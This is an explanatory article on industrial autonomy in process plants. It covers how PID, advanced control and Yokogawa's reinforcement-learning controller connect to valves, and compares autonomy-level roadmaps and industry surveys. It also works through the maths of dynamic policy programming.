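# Industrial autonomy in process plants: roadmaps, trials and the control authority given to AI

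## How process plants are controlled and where an AI system can act

Makers of control equipment use the term "industrial autonomy" for plants where software handles the situations that ordinary automation leaves to people. The plants are oil refineries, chemical works and gas plants, known together as the process industries. They run day and night, and operators must keep many temperatures, pressures, levels and flows near chosen values. Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese supplier of control systems, described the goal in a press release as operations with "learning and adaptive capabilities that allow responses with minimal human interaction". Yokogawa was announcing the best-known trial in the field, in which an AI operated valves on a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, for 35 days. Larger deployments have followed in Japan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

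The word "autonomous" can describe a program that suggests a number to an operator or one that moves a valve with no operator watching. To tell the two apart, we need to know what the software is allowed to do and what can stop it. That depends on where the software connects to the plant's existing control equipment, most of which also acts without an operator's approval.

### From the valve upwards

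In a distillation column, a tall vessel that separates liquids by their boiling points, liquid collects at the bottom and leaves through an outlet pipe with a valve. The pump below runs dry if too much liquid leaves, and the column floods if too little does. A sensor measures the liquid level, which is called a process variable, as is any measured quantity. A controller changes the valve opening, called the manipulated variable, to keep the level at its target, called the setpoint. Control systems usually put all three on a scale from 0 to 100%.

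In the first large continuous plants people did this job by hand, with one operator for each valve, as Skogestad (2023) recounts in *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements*, a review of industrial practice. That soon became impractical. Controllers that simply switched the valve on or off made the process oscillate, so during the 1920s plants moved to controllers that adjust the valve in proportion to the error. Such a controller needs a resting opening for the valve and a gain, which fixes how far the valve moves for each point of error. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the setpoint is 50%, the measured level 54%, the resting opening 40% and the gain 2. Then:

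valve opening = 40 + 2 × (54 − 50) = 48%

The level is too high, so the valve opens 8 points beyond its resting position and more liquid drains out.

Suppose the feed to the column rises permanently, and the valve must now be 48% open to carry the liquid away. The level then stays at 54% instead of returning to 50%, because any lower level would bring the valve back below 48%. Operators of the early controllers had to correct the resting opening themselves. Manufacturers later automated the correction, which is now the integral part of PID (proportional-integral-derivative) control, the standard method for a single loop. The integral part adds to the opening as long as an error lasts. With an integral time of ten minutes, a steady error of 4 points adds another 8 points of opening every ten minutes. The additions stop when the level is back at 50%, by which time the resting opening has in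 effect moved from 40% to 48%. The derivative part responds to how fast the error is changing, and process plants rarely use it.

Written out in full, with *e* for the measured level minus the setpoint, the valve opening *u* is

$$u(t) = u_0 + K_c\left[e(t) + \frac{1}{\tau_I}\int e\,dt + \tau_D\frac{de}{dt}\right]$$

where *u*₀ is the resting opening, *K*c the gain, and *τ*I and *τ*D the integral and derivative times. A valve on the inlet would need the opposite sign, and commercial systems have a setting for that.

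The distributed control system (DCS) is the plant's main set of control computers and operator screens. It runs the control loops and sends commands to the valves. A large site has thousands of loops. Kano and Ogawa count 5,006 across 24 production units at Mitsubishi Chemical's Mizushima plant in *The State of the Art in Advanced Chemical Process Control in Japan*. Some loops already control other loops. In a cascade, for example, a level controller writes the setpoint of a faster flow controller, which adjusts the valve.

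A single PID loop works from one measurement and moves one valve. In a distillation column, however, adding heat at the bottom changes the level, pressure, temperatures and product purity together. Advanced process control (APC), usually in the form of model predictive control, is software that sits above the loops and adjusts many setpoints at once. *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology* (Qin and Badgwell, 2003) describes the control cycle. The software uses a model to predict how the plant will respond, computes a sequence of future adjustments, sends only the first to the plant, and then repeats the calculation with fresh measurements. APC earns money by keeping the process steadier. If an impurity varies less, the plant can move its setpoint closer to the permitted maximum without exceeding it.

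An optimiser may sit above these layers and calculate the most economical steady way to run the plant. In its simplest form, it minimises the cost of feed and energy minus the value of the products, then passes the resulting targets down. Control Engineering's *Advanced process control and real-time optimization* classes both APC and the optimiser as optional but profitable. Skogestad finds that industry usually has no optimisation layer, so people work out the targets or the control layer has to do this instead.

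The DCS and APC timings below come from *MPC*, a review by Darby, Harmse and Nikolaou, practitioners of predictive control. The optimiser timings come from Qin and Badgwell.

| Layer | What it may change | How often it acts |
|---|---|---|
| PID loops in the DCS | Valve openings, and setpoints of other loops in a cascade | Under a second to several seconds |
| APC | Setpoints of PID loops, and sometimes valve openings | Every 30 seconds to 2 minutes |
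| Unit optimiser | Targets for the control layer of one unit | About every hour |
| Plant-wide optimiser | Targets for each unit | About every day |
| Operator | Setpoints, valve openings in manual mode, and whether a layer above the loops is on | When needed |

Engineers deliberately make each control layer slower than the one beneath it. Skogestad's rule of thumb is that it should respond at least 4 times, and preferably 10 times, more slowly. A simple loop covers 98% of the distance to a new setpoint in four time constants, so its response is nearly complete by the time the layer above responds. At a ratio of 3 or less, the layers start to interfere with each other. A level controller above a flow loop with a time constant of 10 seconds should therefore have a time constant of at least 40 seconds, and preferably 100. An AI that writes setpoints needs the same separation from the layer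 below, while one that moves a valve must respond as fast as the process requires.

Two other kinds of equipment work alongside this ladder. An interlock is fixed logic that blocks or forces an action when a stated condition holds. On the example column, it might block the start of the outlet pump while the level is under 10%. A safety instrumented system (SIS) has its own sensors, logic and valves, and brings the plant to a safe state when a measurement passes a limit, for example by cutting off feed and heat at a level of 95%. Neither helps hold the level at 50%. Interlocks can run in the DCS, as they do in Yokogawa's product, but plants keep the SIS separate so that one fault does not disable both control and protection.

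### Three ways to connect an AI

Go back to the column, with the level at 54%, the setpoint at 50% and the valve at 48%. An AI system calculates that the column would run better with a little more liquid in it. (The sums leave out integral action, which would only add a slow drift to each.)

In advisory use, the AI displays a suggested setpoint of 52%. The valve stays at 48% unless the operator enters 52% or another value.

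In setpoint control, the AI itself changes the loop's setpoint to 52%. The loop recalculates the valve opening as 40 + 2 × (54 − 52) = 44%, so the valve closes by 4 percentage points. Nobody approves the change, but an ordinary loop still adjusts the valve from moment to moment.

In direct control, the AI sends a valve opening of 46% straight to the valve, bypassing the loop's formula. Given a setpoint of 51%, the loop would have calculated the same opening, but the AI does not need to calculate a setpoint. It can calculate a single valve opening from a dozen temperatures, levels and flows.

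If the AI stalls while adjusting the level setpoint, and the setpoint freezes at 52%, the control loop keeps holding the level near 52% as the feed rises and falls. If the AI stalls while moving the valve directly, and the valve freezes at 46%, nothing controls the level. Should the column need the valve at 48% to carry its liquid away, more liquid enters than leaves, and the level rises slowly until the AI recovers, an operator notices or a protective function trips. Direct control therefore needs a fallback that returns the valve to an ordinary loop or to a person.

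Yokogawa lists the same three uses in a reference table at the end of its 2022 release. The AI can propose target values to operators, enter target values itself where PID or APC already runs, or enter the manipulated variable. Yokogawa calls the third use autonomous control and recommends it where PID and APC cannot do the job. A plant may therefore give AI direct control of a valve without first using it for advice or setpoints. Since these places had no working loop to begin with, the natural fallback is manual control by an operator who still knows how to run the valve.

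The AI is installed in about the same place as APC was before it. Predictive control has traditionally run on a separate server outside the DCS and passed setpoints to the PID loops, according to ABB Review (2014), the journal of another control-system supplier. Yokogawa's AI runs on a dedicated station just above the DCS and exchanges data with it over OPC, a common industrial standard, according to *Smart control, real impact* (2025), by Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues at Yokogawa and its subsidiary KBC. In the academic literature, *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023) likewise describes machine learning that takes over an existing role, supplying setpoints in place of the optimiser or a control rule in place of the predictive controller.

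### Why people still work some valves by hand

Operators still work some valves by hand, although PID control dates from the 1930s and predictive control from the 1970s. Yokogawa gives several reasons. PID works poorly when several disturbances arrive together or the target keeps changing. APC relies on a model, which fits poorly when liquids vaporise rapidly or when the raw material or machinery changes a good deal. Rain can cool outdoor equipment suddenly, and experienced operators then halt the automatic control and change settings and outputs themselves. Aims can also conflict. At the trial column, the operators had to keep the liquid at a suitable level and the product within specification while using as much waste heat as possible, and a heat setting that saves fuel can prevent them from meeting the other two aims.

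Yokogawa sells a product for these valves, and much manual operation has more ordinary causes. An article from ISA, the International Society of Automation, repeats the engineer David Ender's finding that plants ran 30% of their control loops in manual. It also cites a 2001 report from a British government programme that linked those loops to heavy operating losses. Kano and Ogawa give 70% in automatic as the average in the literature, but they rely partly on Ender, so their figure is not fully independent confirmation. Ender's figure is more than thirty years old and is not a reliable guide to current practice.

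In their own case, a monomer plant with 190 PID loops, 90% of the controllers stayed in automatic for a month, well above that average. Even so, the operators had tuned the loops so loosely that they constantly had to change setpoints and intervene manually. Engineers retuned 112 loops in 12 days without introducing a new algorithm, and the variation in the controlled variables fell by 37% on average. Skogestad describes a related problem in level control. When too much integral action makes a level cycle slowly, operators instinctively reduce the gain, which makes the cycling worse, and they eventually stop trying to fix it.

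Skogestad also argues that standard control elements from the 1960s can do more than their reputation suggests. Feedforward control acts on a measured disturbance, such as a drop in feed temperature, before its effect reaches the product. A selector switches a valve from one control aim to another when the process nears a limit. Engineers who can design such schemes have become scarce in industry, so when a company reports that conventional control could not run a valve, it is fair to ask which schemes it tried and who designed them. An AI may still be cheaper for a plant that lacks those engineers, but that would not show that conventional control could not have worked.

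### Computers have held this authority since 1959

Machines have long changed plant settings without approval. *Control and the Digital Computer* (Bennett, 2002) dates the first industrial computer control system to March 1959, at a Texaco unit in Port Arthur, Texas. The computer took 103 measurements and had 14 outputs. Nine outputs adjusted the setpoints of ordinary controllers and the other five went straight to the reactor feed valves, so the first installation used both setpoint control and direct control. Computer control spread quickly. That same year, *How To Plan Computer Control* (Phister, 1959), written by an engineer at the company that supplied Texaco's computer, set out a plan that many large firms were already following to put their main processes under closed-loop computer control.

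*We've Heard of ROLMs; But What the Heck is a Dual-ROLM?* (2011) is a recollection of computing in paper mills, where an IBM 1800 computer supervised the controllers on the control-room panel. On a first visit, the narrator was "a bit spooked" to see the knobs turn by themselves as the computer changed the setpoints.

Full direct control came in 1962. Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) used a computer to control 98 loops at a soda ash plant in Fleetwood, England, for three years. Monsanto had heard of the project and started a three-month trial in Texas a few months before ICI's system began running. Shell applied predictive control in 1973. When Kano and Ogawa did their survey, the Mizushima plant had 54 applications of linear predictive control, about one for every hundred PID loops.

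Most of these write setpoints, but predictive controllers sometimes set a valve's opening directly. Darby and colleagues explain that engineers allow this when a valve is fully open or fully shut more than a quarter of the time, because its PID loop is then controlling little and the predictive controller can run closer to the valve's true limit. In their worked example of two linked columns, the predictive controller writes six setpoints and the opening of one pressure valve, which is often wide open. The drawback is that the predictive controller, which runs more slowly than the PID loop, must handle disturbances that the loop used to absorb. They also mention that a modern DCS can switch to a different control scheme when the predictive controller fails or someone turns it off, which is a fallback in the sense used above.

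Learning systems differ from earlier controllers in where the control rule comes from. Engineers programmed the Fleetwood computer by pushing pegs into a board, one for each bit of memory, and they knew what it contained. A predictive controller uses a model that engineers identified by testing the plant, with the limits written in. Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error using a numerical reward, and no engineer writes the resulting rule. Unease about this predates the current systems. Kano and Ogawa report a 2009 survey of Japanese industry in which 17 of 19 respondents did not use any control based on artificial intelligence. They add that engineers and operators had come to distrust self-tuning controllers, which adjust their own parameters, as black boxes.

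### Five questions about control authority

Control authority, as the term is used from here on, means which variables a system may change without approval, how far and how fast, in which plant conditions, and what can override it. Five questions pin it down for any given installation:

1. Which variables may the AI change?
2. Does it write setpoints, or does it write to the valve directly?
3. What range may it use, and how fast may it move?
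4. In which plant conditions may it act?
5. What overrides it, and what takes over when that happens?

For the example column, a cautious set of answers might limit the AI to changing one variable, the level setpoint, between 45% and 55% and by at most 1 point a minute. It may act only during steady running at normal feed, not during start-up or shutdown. The operator can switch it off at any time, and the interlocks and the SIS work regardless of what it does. If its signal disappears, the loop goes back to a setpoint of 50%.

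The limits on the setpoint also limit the valve opening, at least at first. With the level at 54% and a gain of 2, a setpoint of 45% gives an opening of 58%, and a setpoint of 55% gives 38%, so the AI cannot suddenly close the outlet. A direct controller with the full travel of the valve could close it in a single step, and the answers to the fourth and fifth questions would then matter much more.

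Direct control of a valve does not always give an AI more authority. An AI that may set the valve only between 44% and 50% has less authority than one that may write any level setpoint from 0 to 100%, because the second could make a working PID loop drain the column. An advisory AI formally has no authority, but an operator who accepts every suggestion at once may be giving it a good deal in practice. Headlines usually report the length of a run, but readers cannot answer any of the five questions from that figure. Even in a run of 35 days, the risk depends on how far the software could have moved the valve and on who or what would have stopped it.

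## What industry roadmaps and surveys say about autonomy

Companies rarely publish the limits they put on an AI controller. When they describe how autonomous a plant is, they usually pick a number from 0 to 5, on a scale borrowed from self-driving cars. *The autonomous industrial plant* (Gamer, Hoernicke and colleagues at the supplier ABB, 2020) bases its six levels for process plants on the standard for automated driving. Other organisations have published scales with the same numbers but different meanings, and suppliers now use these scales to ask customers what level their plants have reached.

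A number of this kind describes a whole plant or unit, so it corresponds only loosely to control authority, which belongs to one connection between a piece of software and a variable.

### Yokogawa's levels

Yokogawa calls its roadmap IA2IA, for "Industrial Automation to Industrial Autonomy". Its *What is IA2IA?* repeats the 2022 press release's definition of industrial autonomy, which stresses learning and adapting. Learning separates autonomy from automation, which runs a pre-programmed sequence and leaves the rest to people. Yokogawa expects operators to move on to "higher-level optimization tasks".

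- **Levels 0 and 1, manual and semi-automated.** People do many operations by hand from paper instructions. Automation covers some steps, mainly those where people tend to make mistakes.
- **Level 2, automated.** The control system runs most of production. People are responsible for safety and deal with anything outside normal operation.
- **Level 3, semi-autonomous.** Some components can learn and cope with situations that nobody programmed. People coordinate them.
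- **Level 4, autonomous orchestration.** Most equipment runs itself and works together, under certain conditions. When those conditions do not hold, operators must take control.
- **Level 5, autonomous operations.** Nobody needs to do anything, and the arrangement extends to supply-chain partners. Yokogawa calls this "a highly idealized state".

*Industrial autonomy*, by Yokogawa strategists Chen and Fiske, uses a pump with a leaking seal to illustrate levels 3 to 5 of the autonomy scale. At level 3, the pump's software takes account of the liquid, because a hazardous leak requires the process to shut down at once, while a pump leaking water may be able to run until someone repairs it. At level 4, the system also picks a convenient time for the repair and a qualified technician. At level 5, the site 3D-prints the part and a robot fits it.

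Much of what the pump gains at higher autonomy levels is maintenance planning, and very little is authority over the process. On the distillation column, an AI that may move the liquid-level setpoint between 45% and 55% fits at level 3 as an "autonomous component". An AI that may move the outlet valve through its full range fits there too, although it could flood the column.

Under Yokogawa's definition of level 5, the autonomous system would be "responsible for all safety-critical functions". Plants today leave those functions to a separate safety instrumented system. By contrast, ACHEMA's *From control loop to learning system*, a 2026 trend report from a trade fair for the process industries, keeps the safety layer separate even in an autonomous plant.

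### Who handles an abnormal situation

ARC Advisory Group, a market research and consulting firm, published the autonomy scale that most others now build on. Ordinary PID loops are at level 2. Level 3 adds logic for exceptions that the programmers foresaw, such as a batch controller that stops production when the product drifts out of specification. True autonomy begins at level 4, and only for certain situations. ARC's example is a system that detects an imminent pump failure, switches to the standby pump and notifies people, who then have to repair the first pump and return it to service.

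Plant owners have their own version of ARC's levels 3 to 5, reworked by a joint group from WIB and NAMUR, two associations of companies that use automation equipment. *Achieving Autonomous Operations*, by Litjens, Henkel and Opmeer, describes the result. The three spent their careers at Cargill, Nobian and Shell, which buy control systems and do not depend on selling them.

| Scheme | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
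|---|---|---|---|
| Yokogawa | People coordinate; learning components handle some unprogrammed situations | Operators take over when the stated conditions do not hold | The system handles everything |
| ARC Advisory Group | People handle whatever the programmers did not foresee | The system handles certain failures; people repair and restore | People may not be needed, and may be far away |
| WIB and NAMUR, in Litjens and colleagues | People step in outside defined operating conditions | On selected units, the system runs from one planned shutdown to the next | The same on all units; people do maintenance during planned shutdowns |

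The schemes differ most at level 4. If something unforeseen happens on a level 4 unit, Yokogawa's scale requires an operator to take over, so the company must keep someone on shift who is still able to do so. On the WIB and NAMUR scale, people attend only to less autonomous units, so nobody needs to stand by for this one. On ARC's scale, the system handles the failures it was built for and needs people for any others. A company could truthfully report "level 4" with any of these staffing arrangements.

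Yokogawa and Control Global's *Industrial autonomy* disagree about who is in charge at level 3. Yokogawa has people orchestrating the components, while *Industrial autonomy* has the autonomous system lead from level 3 upwards, with people assisting it.

The schemes also disagree on what technology a plant needs to reach each level. Litjens and colleagues describe a chemical company that reaches level 3 by installing feedforward and model predictive control. It reaches level 4 with state-based automation, in which the control system recognises whether the plant is starting up, running or shutting down and responds accordingly. For level 5 it adds adaptive loops and automatic fallbacks for failed instruments. None of the steps up to level 4 needs a system that learns. The Mizushima plant, with its 54 predictive controllers, would therefore have units at level 3 on the users' scale. On Yokogawa's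 scale the same units would presumably be at level 2, because a conventional predictive controller does not learn. ARC places the PID loop at level 2, while Process Online's *The road from automation to autonomous systems* places it at level 1.

*Industrial autonomous systems*, a survey of definitions, finds no consensus on what such a system is or how it differs from intelligent automation. In *Unmanned and Autonomous Systems*, Borghesan, Zagorowska and Mercangöz define autonomy by task rather than by level, as the ability of an automation system to complete a task without human intervention. Even an ordinary feedback loop then counts as autonomous at its own small task, but the definition is useful because people have to specify the task.

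Borghesan and colleagues write that today's automation "cannot handle most abnormal events without operator intervention". The operator's response is often a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to stop a machine or divert a flow. To develop software that makes this decision, engineers first need a simulator that can reproduce the event, which the common simulation packages do poorly.

How autonomous a plant can become also depends on its design. Borghesan and colleagues think an air separation unit could run unattended with current technology, but a pulp and paper mill could not. Recycle streams, shared heat and a lack of storage between units let problems spread from one unit to another. A company can make unattended operation easier without more advanced software by adding a buffer tank or a spare machine, but it loses some of the efficiency of a tighter design.

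They also note that control may need to pass in the opposite direction in a plant than in a car. A car's software hands over to the driver when it cannot handle a situation. If a plant's operators work from a distant control room and the connection fails, the software must take over from them, or a safety system must shut down or pause the plant.

This is a university paper, but ABB, a supplier, sponsored Mercangöz's post at Imperial College London from 2021 to 2025. Isaksson and Gamer disclose the sponsorship in *Autonomous systems*, an article in ABB's own journal. The paper stresses what present technology cannot do, so its conclusions do not obviously favor ABB.

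### The reasons companies give

Litjens (2024), in *WIB Autonomous Operations*, gives the plant owners' case. Autonomy would keep people out of hazardous areas and reduce night shifts, which are bad for health and make the job harder to fill. Plants would run in a standard, reproducible way, with fewer mistakes. Better process efficiency would save money and reduce environmental impact.

Suppliers put more weight on retirement. Yokogawa's survey report *The Outlook for the Shift to Industrial Autonomy* (2020) presents autonomous operation as a way to offset the loss of highly experienced staff. The customers surveyed were less concerned with staffing. Only 22% put optimising staffing levels among their top four priorities, while 48% named productivity as a key target. In Schneider Electric's *Global Study Shows Energy Industry Ramping Up Investment in Autonomous Operations* (2026), 52% of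 executives warned that delay would worsen talent shortages, but more of them (59%) were worried about rising operating costs.

How much a company should spend on autonomy depends largely on why it wants it. Borghesan and colleagues point out that if the aim is profit, the company should compare the extra profit from a new algorithm with the cost of building it. If there is nobody to hire, it should compare building the algorithm with not running the plant. A project that seems poor value in the first comparison may easily be worthwhile in the second.

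Energy use comes up throughout the roadmaps and surveys. Yokogawa observes that older sites stand to gain the most from autonomy because they use more energy and run less efficiently, but their designers did not plan for reduced human intervention. New sites can include robots and sensors from the start.

Some of the benefits do not depend on AI. ABB built a "one-button start-up" for Aasta Hansteen, a gas field 300 km off the Norwegian coast. Isaksson and Gamer report that it saves about 5,000 operator clicks and up to 10 hours per start-up. They write that the key was to automate what the supplier and the customer had learned over many years of running platforms. This is useful evidence for automating start-up, but little evidence for letting a controller that learns operate a valve.

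### Supporting operators or replacing them

Few people in this literature openly argue for removing operators. Schneider's executive vice president, Gwenaelle Avice Huet, describes the shift to autonomy as a way of "empowering" people to do more valuable work. Yokogawa's *A Journey Toward Autonomous Operations* predicts that plants at the semi-autonomous level will stay there for a long time, with people working beside the software and making many of the decisions.

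Customers seem to want much the same kind of autonomy that suppliers describe. In a 2021 survey, Yokogawa asked which description best matched respondents' understanding of how autonomy could apply to their business. Of the respondents, 58% chose a system that "augments human tasks", helps with decisions and adapts to changing conditions, while 29% chose a self-governing system needing little or no human intervention.

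Yokogawa drew a stronger conclusion about jobs than its data support. *The Acceleration of Industrial Autonomy and Its Impact on Sustainable Manufacturing*, its report on that survey, calls fears of workforce reduction "unfounded" because only 6% of roles will disappear. The 6% is roughly the share of respondents who ticked "Reduces or eliminates need for role", averaged across eight roles from field operator to plant manager. Respondents did not estimate how many people would lose their jobs. All of them worked in IT, corporate, or operations, project and plant management, so the survey did not include the operators themselves.

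ABB's research has moved from helping operators towards replacing them. Its Augmented Operator project trained AI on operators' past actions to help them, for example by detecting anomalies. In 2023 ABB began a related project to reduce manual interventions further, in the hope that several AI agents might eventually run large process sections or a whole plant. Records of what good operators do are useful for both purposes.

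There are also practical reasons to stop short of full autonomy. Armin Scheuermann, the chemical engineer and journalist who wrote ACHEMA's report, argues that the highest level of autonomy is not necessarily the most economical, and that a plant making many products in batches needs a different target from a refinery that runs continuously. People who intervene less often may also lose the experience they need in an emergency. Borghesan and colleagues worry that if software deals with every upset except the worst, the few remaining operators may be too detached to handle those, and companies might then be unable to reach full autonomy by small steps.

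### Forecasts for 2023 and 2030

The boldest forecast came from Yokogawa's first large survey, for which the research company Omdia questioned 504 decision makers in the process industries in June and July 2020. According to Yokogawa (2020), 64% expected their primary operations to be autonomous by 2030, which the full report equates with level 5, and 67% expected most decision-making in their plants to be significantly automated in 2023.

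The forecast date of 2023 has passed. The closest thing to a check on the forecast is a poll at NAMUR's annual meeting in November 2025, where ACHEMA reports that most respondents still placed themselves at level 2. The meeting's theme was autonomy, so the audience had more interest in the subject than most. ifak's *Participation in NAMUR General Assembly 2025* (2025) puts attendance at 650. At level 2, people still deal with what falls outside normal operation, so it seems unlikely that most decision-making in such plants was significantly automated two years after the forecast date.

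The poll is rough evidence because ACHEMA gives no percentages and Omdia questioned a different group from NAMUR's members. European plants may also lag behind those in Asia and the Gulf. Still, the forecast looks wrong for a well-equipped part of the industry.

Yokogawa's own staff never seem to have shared their customers' confidence in the 2030 forecast. In 2021, a year after the survey, Chen and Fiske called level 2 "the state of the industry today" and thought level 5 might not arrive in the short to medium term. Yokogawa still describes most workflows as automated or semi-autonomous. The forecast has four years left, however, and AI is improving quickly enough that a late surge in autonomy remains possible.

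### What the later surveys asked

Omdia's second survey for Yokogawa, in September 2021, covered 534 respondents at 390 companies in seven markets, including China, India, Saudi Arabia and the United States. The sample included plant owners as well as equipment makers and systems integrators, which have a commercial interest in autonomy.

Omdia asked respondents how much difference they thought industrial autonomy would make to each of eight applications within three years. For AI-enhanced process optimisation, 42% answered "significant" and another 40% "moderate". Respondents were therefore predicting the effect of autonomy on AI optimisation, not that AI would make their plants autonomous. The question's meaning is not entirely clear, however, because AI optimisation is itself a form of autonomy.

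Yokogawa also reported that adoption was accelerating. In 2020, 30% of companies had implemented semi-autonomous or autonomous operations, and in 2021, 51% were "scaling deployment" of industrial autonomy across several facilities or business functions. These figures come from different questions, and a company with maintenance software at three sites could answer yes to the second without letting any software change a setpoint.

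The largest recent claims come from Schneider Electric, which also sells control systems. Its March 2026 study, done with the polling firm Censuswide and the consultancy Development Economics, surveyed 400 senior energy and chemicals executives in 12 countries. In the first question, they rated their organisation's present and desired "autonomous maturity" on ARC's scale. The average was 3.52 for the present and 4.02 for 2030. Schneider announced that close to a third of operations were "already fully autonomous" and that the industry was running at 70% autonomy.

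The 70% figure comes from dividing 3.52 by 5, but the levels are ranks, so the steps between them aren't necessarily equal. The same calculation would rate a plant with ordinary PID loops, where people do everything else, as 40% autonomous, although ARC sees no true autonomy below level 4.

The average also hides a split. If each executive gave one answer and 31% of them chose level 5, the other 69% must average about 2.9:

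(3.52 − 0.31 × 5) / 0.69 ≈ 2.9

The typical respondent outside the top group was therefore near level 3, where people still handle situations the programmers did not foresee. This is much closer to the mood of the NAMUR meeting than readers would expect from the headline.

Respondents in the top group may not have had ARC's definition in mind. At ARC's Level 5, people may not be needed for any intervention. Pune Prahar's *India emerges as one of the most advanced markets for autonomous energy* (2026) reports that 48% of Indian organisations say they have full autonomy. Schneider Electric's Swedish release, *Europa riskerar att halka efter i klimatomställningen*, puts the figure at 8% for Britain and 25% for Europe as a whole. India has many modern plants, but the sixfold gap with Britain is probably due partly to differences in how people in each country rate themselves.

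The surveys are better evidence about spending and plans, because the respondents control both. In 2020, 42% of respondents planned significant investment in AI over the next three years, behind cyber security at 51%. In 2026, 31.5% called autonomy a critical priority for the next five years, and 34% named up-front cost as an obstacle, more than named any other. Expectations for 2030 may have fallen. Schneider's executives foresee almost 50% full autonomy by then, compared with 64% in Yokogawa's survey, although the samples differ.

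A company's plans to buy software do not show what it will let the software do. Yokogawa's 2021 report includes no questions about whether an AI writes to a setpoint or a valve, within what range, or who can switch it off. An engineer at the plant could answer these questions in five minutes, but a chief executive may well not know the answers.

### "Autonomous" on the label

Product literature uses the word "autonomous" even more loosely. ABB's *Solving Today's Operational Challenges with Autonomous-Ready Solutions* calls products "autonomous-ready", which does not imply that they operate autonomously today. ACHEMA describes an AI platform at ADNOC, the Abu Dhabi oil company, that "autonomously monitors" critical equipment, but monitoring requires no authority over the process. *Sustainability and Industrial Autonomy Converge*, an article on Yokogawa's 2021 survey, applies "autonomous system"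 both to software that suggests changes to operators and to software that makes the changes itself. A plant manager would want to distinguish such advisory use from control.

In November 2026 Yokogawa launched the OpreX Universal Autonomous Control System, a programmable logic controller (PLC) for small and medium-sized plants. A PLC is a rugged industrial computer that runs control programs. AZoRobotics' *Yokogawa to Release OpreX Universal Autonomous Control System R1.01* (2026) links the word "autonomous" to self-diagnosis and self-repair. The controller detects hardware faults early and recovers data held in its memory, which helps keep the computer itself working. Engineers program it in the standard PLC languages, and the functions described do not meet Yokogawa's own test for autonomy, which requires learning and adaptation. Nine days before the launch, Yokogawa had announced AI control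 for its main distributed control system (DCS), under the name CENTUM R7.02.

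## The learning algorithm and its tests on simulated and laboratory plants

The AI that Yokogawa connects to valves uses the Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP) algorithm, which Yokogawa developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology (NAIST), a Japanese graduate university, and announced in 2018. FKDPP is a form of reinforcement learning, so it learns by trial and error. Because this would be expensive and sometimes dangerous on a working column, most of the trials take place in a simulator. The authority such a controller deserves therefore depends on what it learned there and how closely the simulator resembles the plant.

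### States, actions and rewards

On the example column, the state is the set of measurements the controller receives, such as the level, temperatures and flows. An action is a move the controller can make, such as opening the outlet valve by 1 point. The reward is a score for the result, calculated with a formula that engineers wrote. The policy is the control rule, which gives the probability of each action in each state. In training, the software repeatedly runs the plant or simulator under the current policy, records what happens and adjusts the policy to make well-rewarded actions more likely.

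An action that helps now may cause trouble later, so the software maximises a sum of future rewards in which distant ones count for less:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots\right]$$

With a discount factor *γ* of 0.95, a reward ten steps ahead counts for about 60% of an immediate one, and a reward fifty steps ahead for 8%.

*A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes reinforcement learning as finding an approximately optimal policy "simply through sampling". The algorithm doesn't need to be given the plant's equations, although engineers usually have to write them for the simulator. Engineers also have to include everything they care about in the reward. If they leave out valve wear, the policy may move the valve constantly.

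### Small changes of policy

Azar, Gómez and Kappen (2010) derived the core of the algorithm in *Dynamic Policy Programming*. They subtract a penalty from the reward when a new policy departs from the previous one. The penalty is the relative entropy between the two policies divided by a constant *η*, so a smaller *η* penalizes the same change more heavily. Relative entropy is a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are.

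From this they obtain a rule for updating a preference, *Ψ*, for each action *a* in each state *x*:

$$\Psi_{k+1}(x,a)=\Psi_k(x,a)+r(x,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\bar\Psi_k(x')\right]-\bar\Psi_k(x)$$

Here *k* counts the updates, *x′* is the state that follows the action, and the bar means an average over the actions, weighted by how likely the policy is to choose each. In words, the new preference is the old one, plus the reward, plus the discounted average preference in the next state, minus the average preference in the present state. An action gains on the alternatives if it earns more reward or leads to better states than they do. The preferences then determine the policy:

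$$\pi_k(a|x)=\frac{e^{\eta\Psi_k(x,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\eta\Psi_k(x,b)}}$$

Suppose the level is too high and the trial ends after one move, so that the next-state term drops out. Opening the valve earns a reward of 1 and leaving it alone earns 0. Both preferences start at 0, so each action has a probability of 50%. With *η* at 1, the probability of opening the valve rises to 73% after one update, 88% after two and 95% after three. With *η* at 0.1, it rises only to 52%, 55% and 57%. A method that always switched to the best action so far would jump from 50% to 100%, even if a faulty reading had produced the result.

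Because each update adds to the last, random errors tend to cancel. Azar and colleagues prove a bound on the loss in performance that depends on the average error over all updates, while the bounds for two standard methods depend on the largest single error. They also prove that the exact version of the algorithm converges to the best policy, but their bound on its speed is very loose. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and *γ* is 0.95, no policy can fall short of the best by more than 40, yet after 30 updates the bound is still nearly 2,000. The bound therefore cannot show whether 30 updates are enough for a plant. The proof also assumes a finite number of states, which a plant does not have.

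The penalty restrains changes to the policy during training. It does not limit how far the valve moves, so the finished policy may still move a valve from shut to fully open.

### What the kernel and the factorial form add

Six measurements divided into ten bands each give a million states, and a real column has many more than six measurements, so training could never cover every state. Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (KDPP), which NAIST first developed for robots, replaces the table of preferences with a function built from a kernel, a formula for how similar two states are. With a common bell-shaped kernel and a width of 2 points, levels of 54% and 55% have a similarity of 0.88, so what the software learns at one applies almost fully at the other. Levels of 54% and 60% have a similarity of 0.01, so almost nothing carries over.

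The factorial form reduces the number of scores the algorithm has to learn. For example, nine valves with five possible moves each have 5⁹ = 1,953,125 combinations of moves. Scoring each valve's moves separately leaves 9 × 5 = 45 scores to learn.

The drawback is that the software no longer scores combinations of moves, and some moves are good only together. In a distillation column, operators can sharpen the separation by adding heat at the bottom while returning more liquid at the top. Either change alone can push a product out of specification. Suppose that making both changes gives a reward of 4, making neither gives 0 and making only one gives −5. If the other valve stays put 90% of the time, the expected reward for moving is 0.9 × (−5) + 0.1 × 4 = −4.1, compared with −0.5 for staying put. The software therefore learns to leave each valve where it is, although moving both would be best.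 Moving a valve has the higher expected reward only if the other valve already moves more than about 36% of the time.

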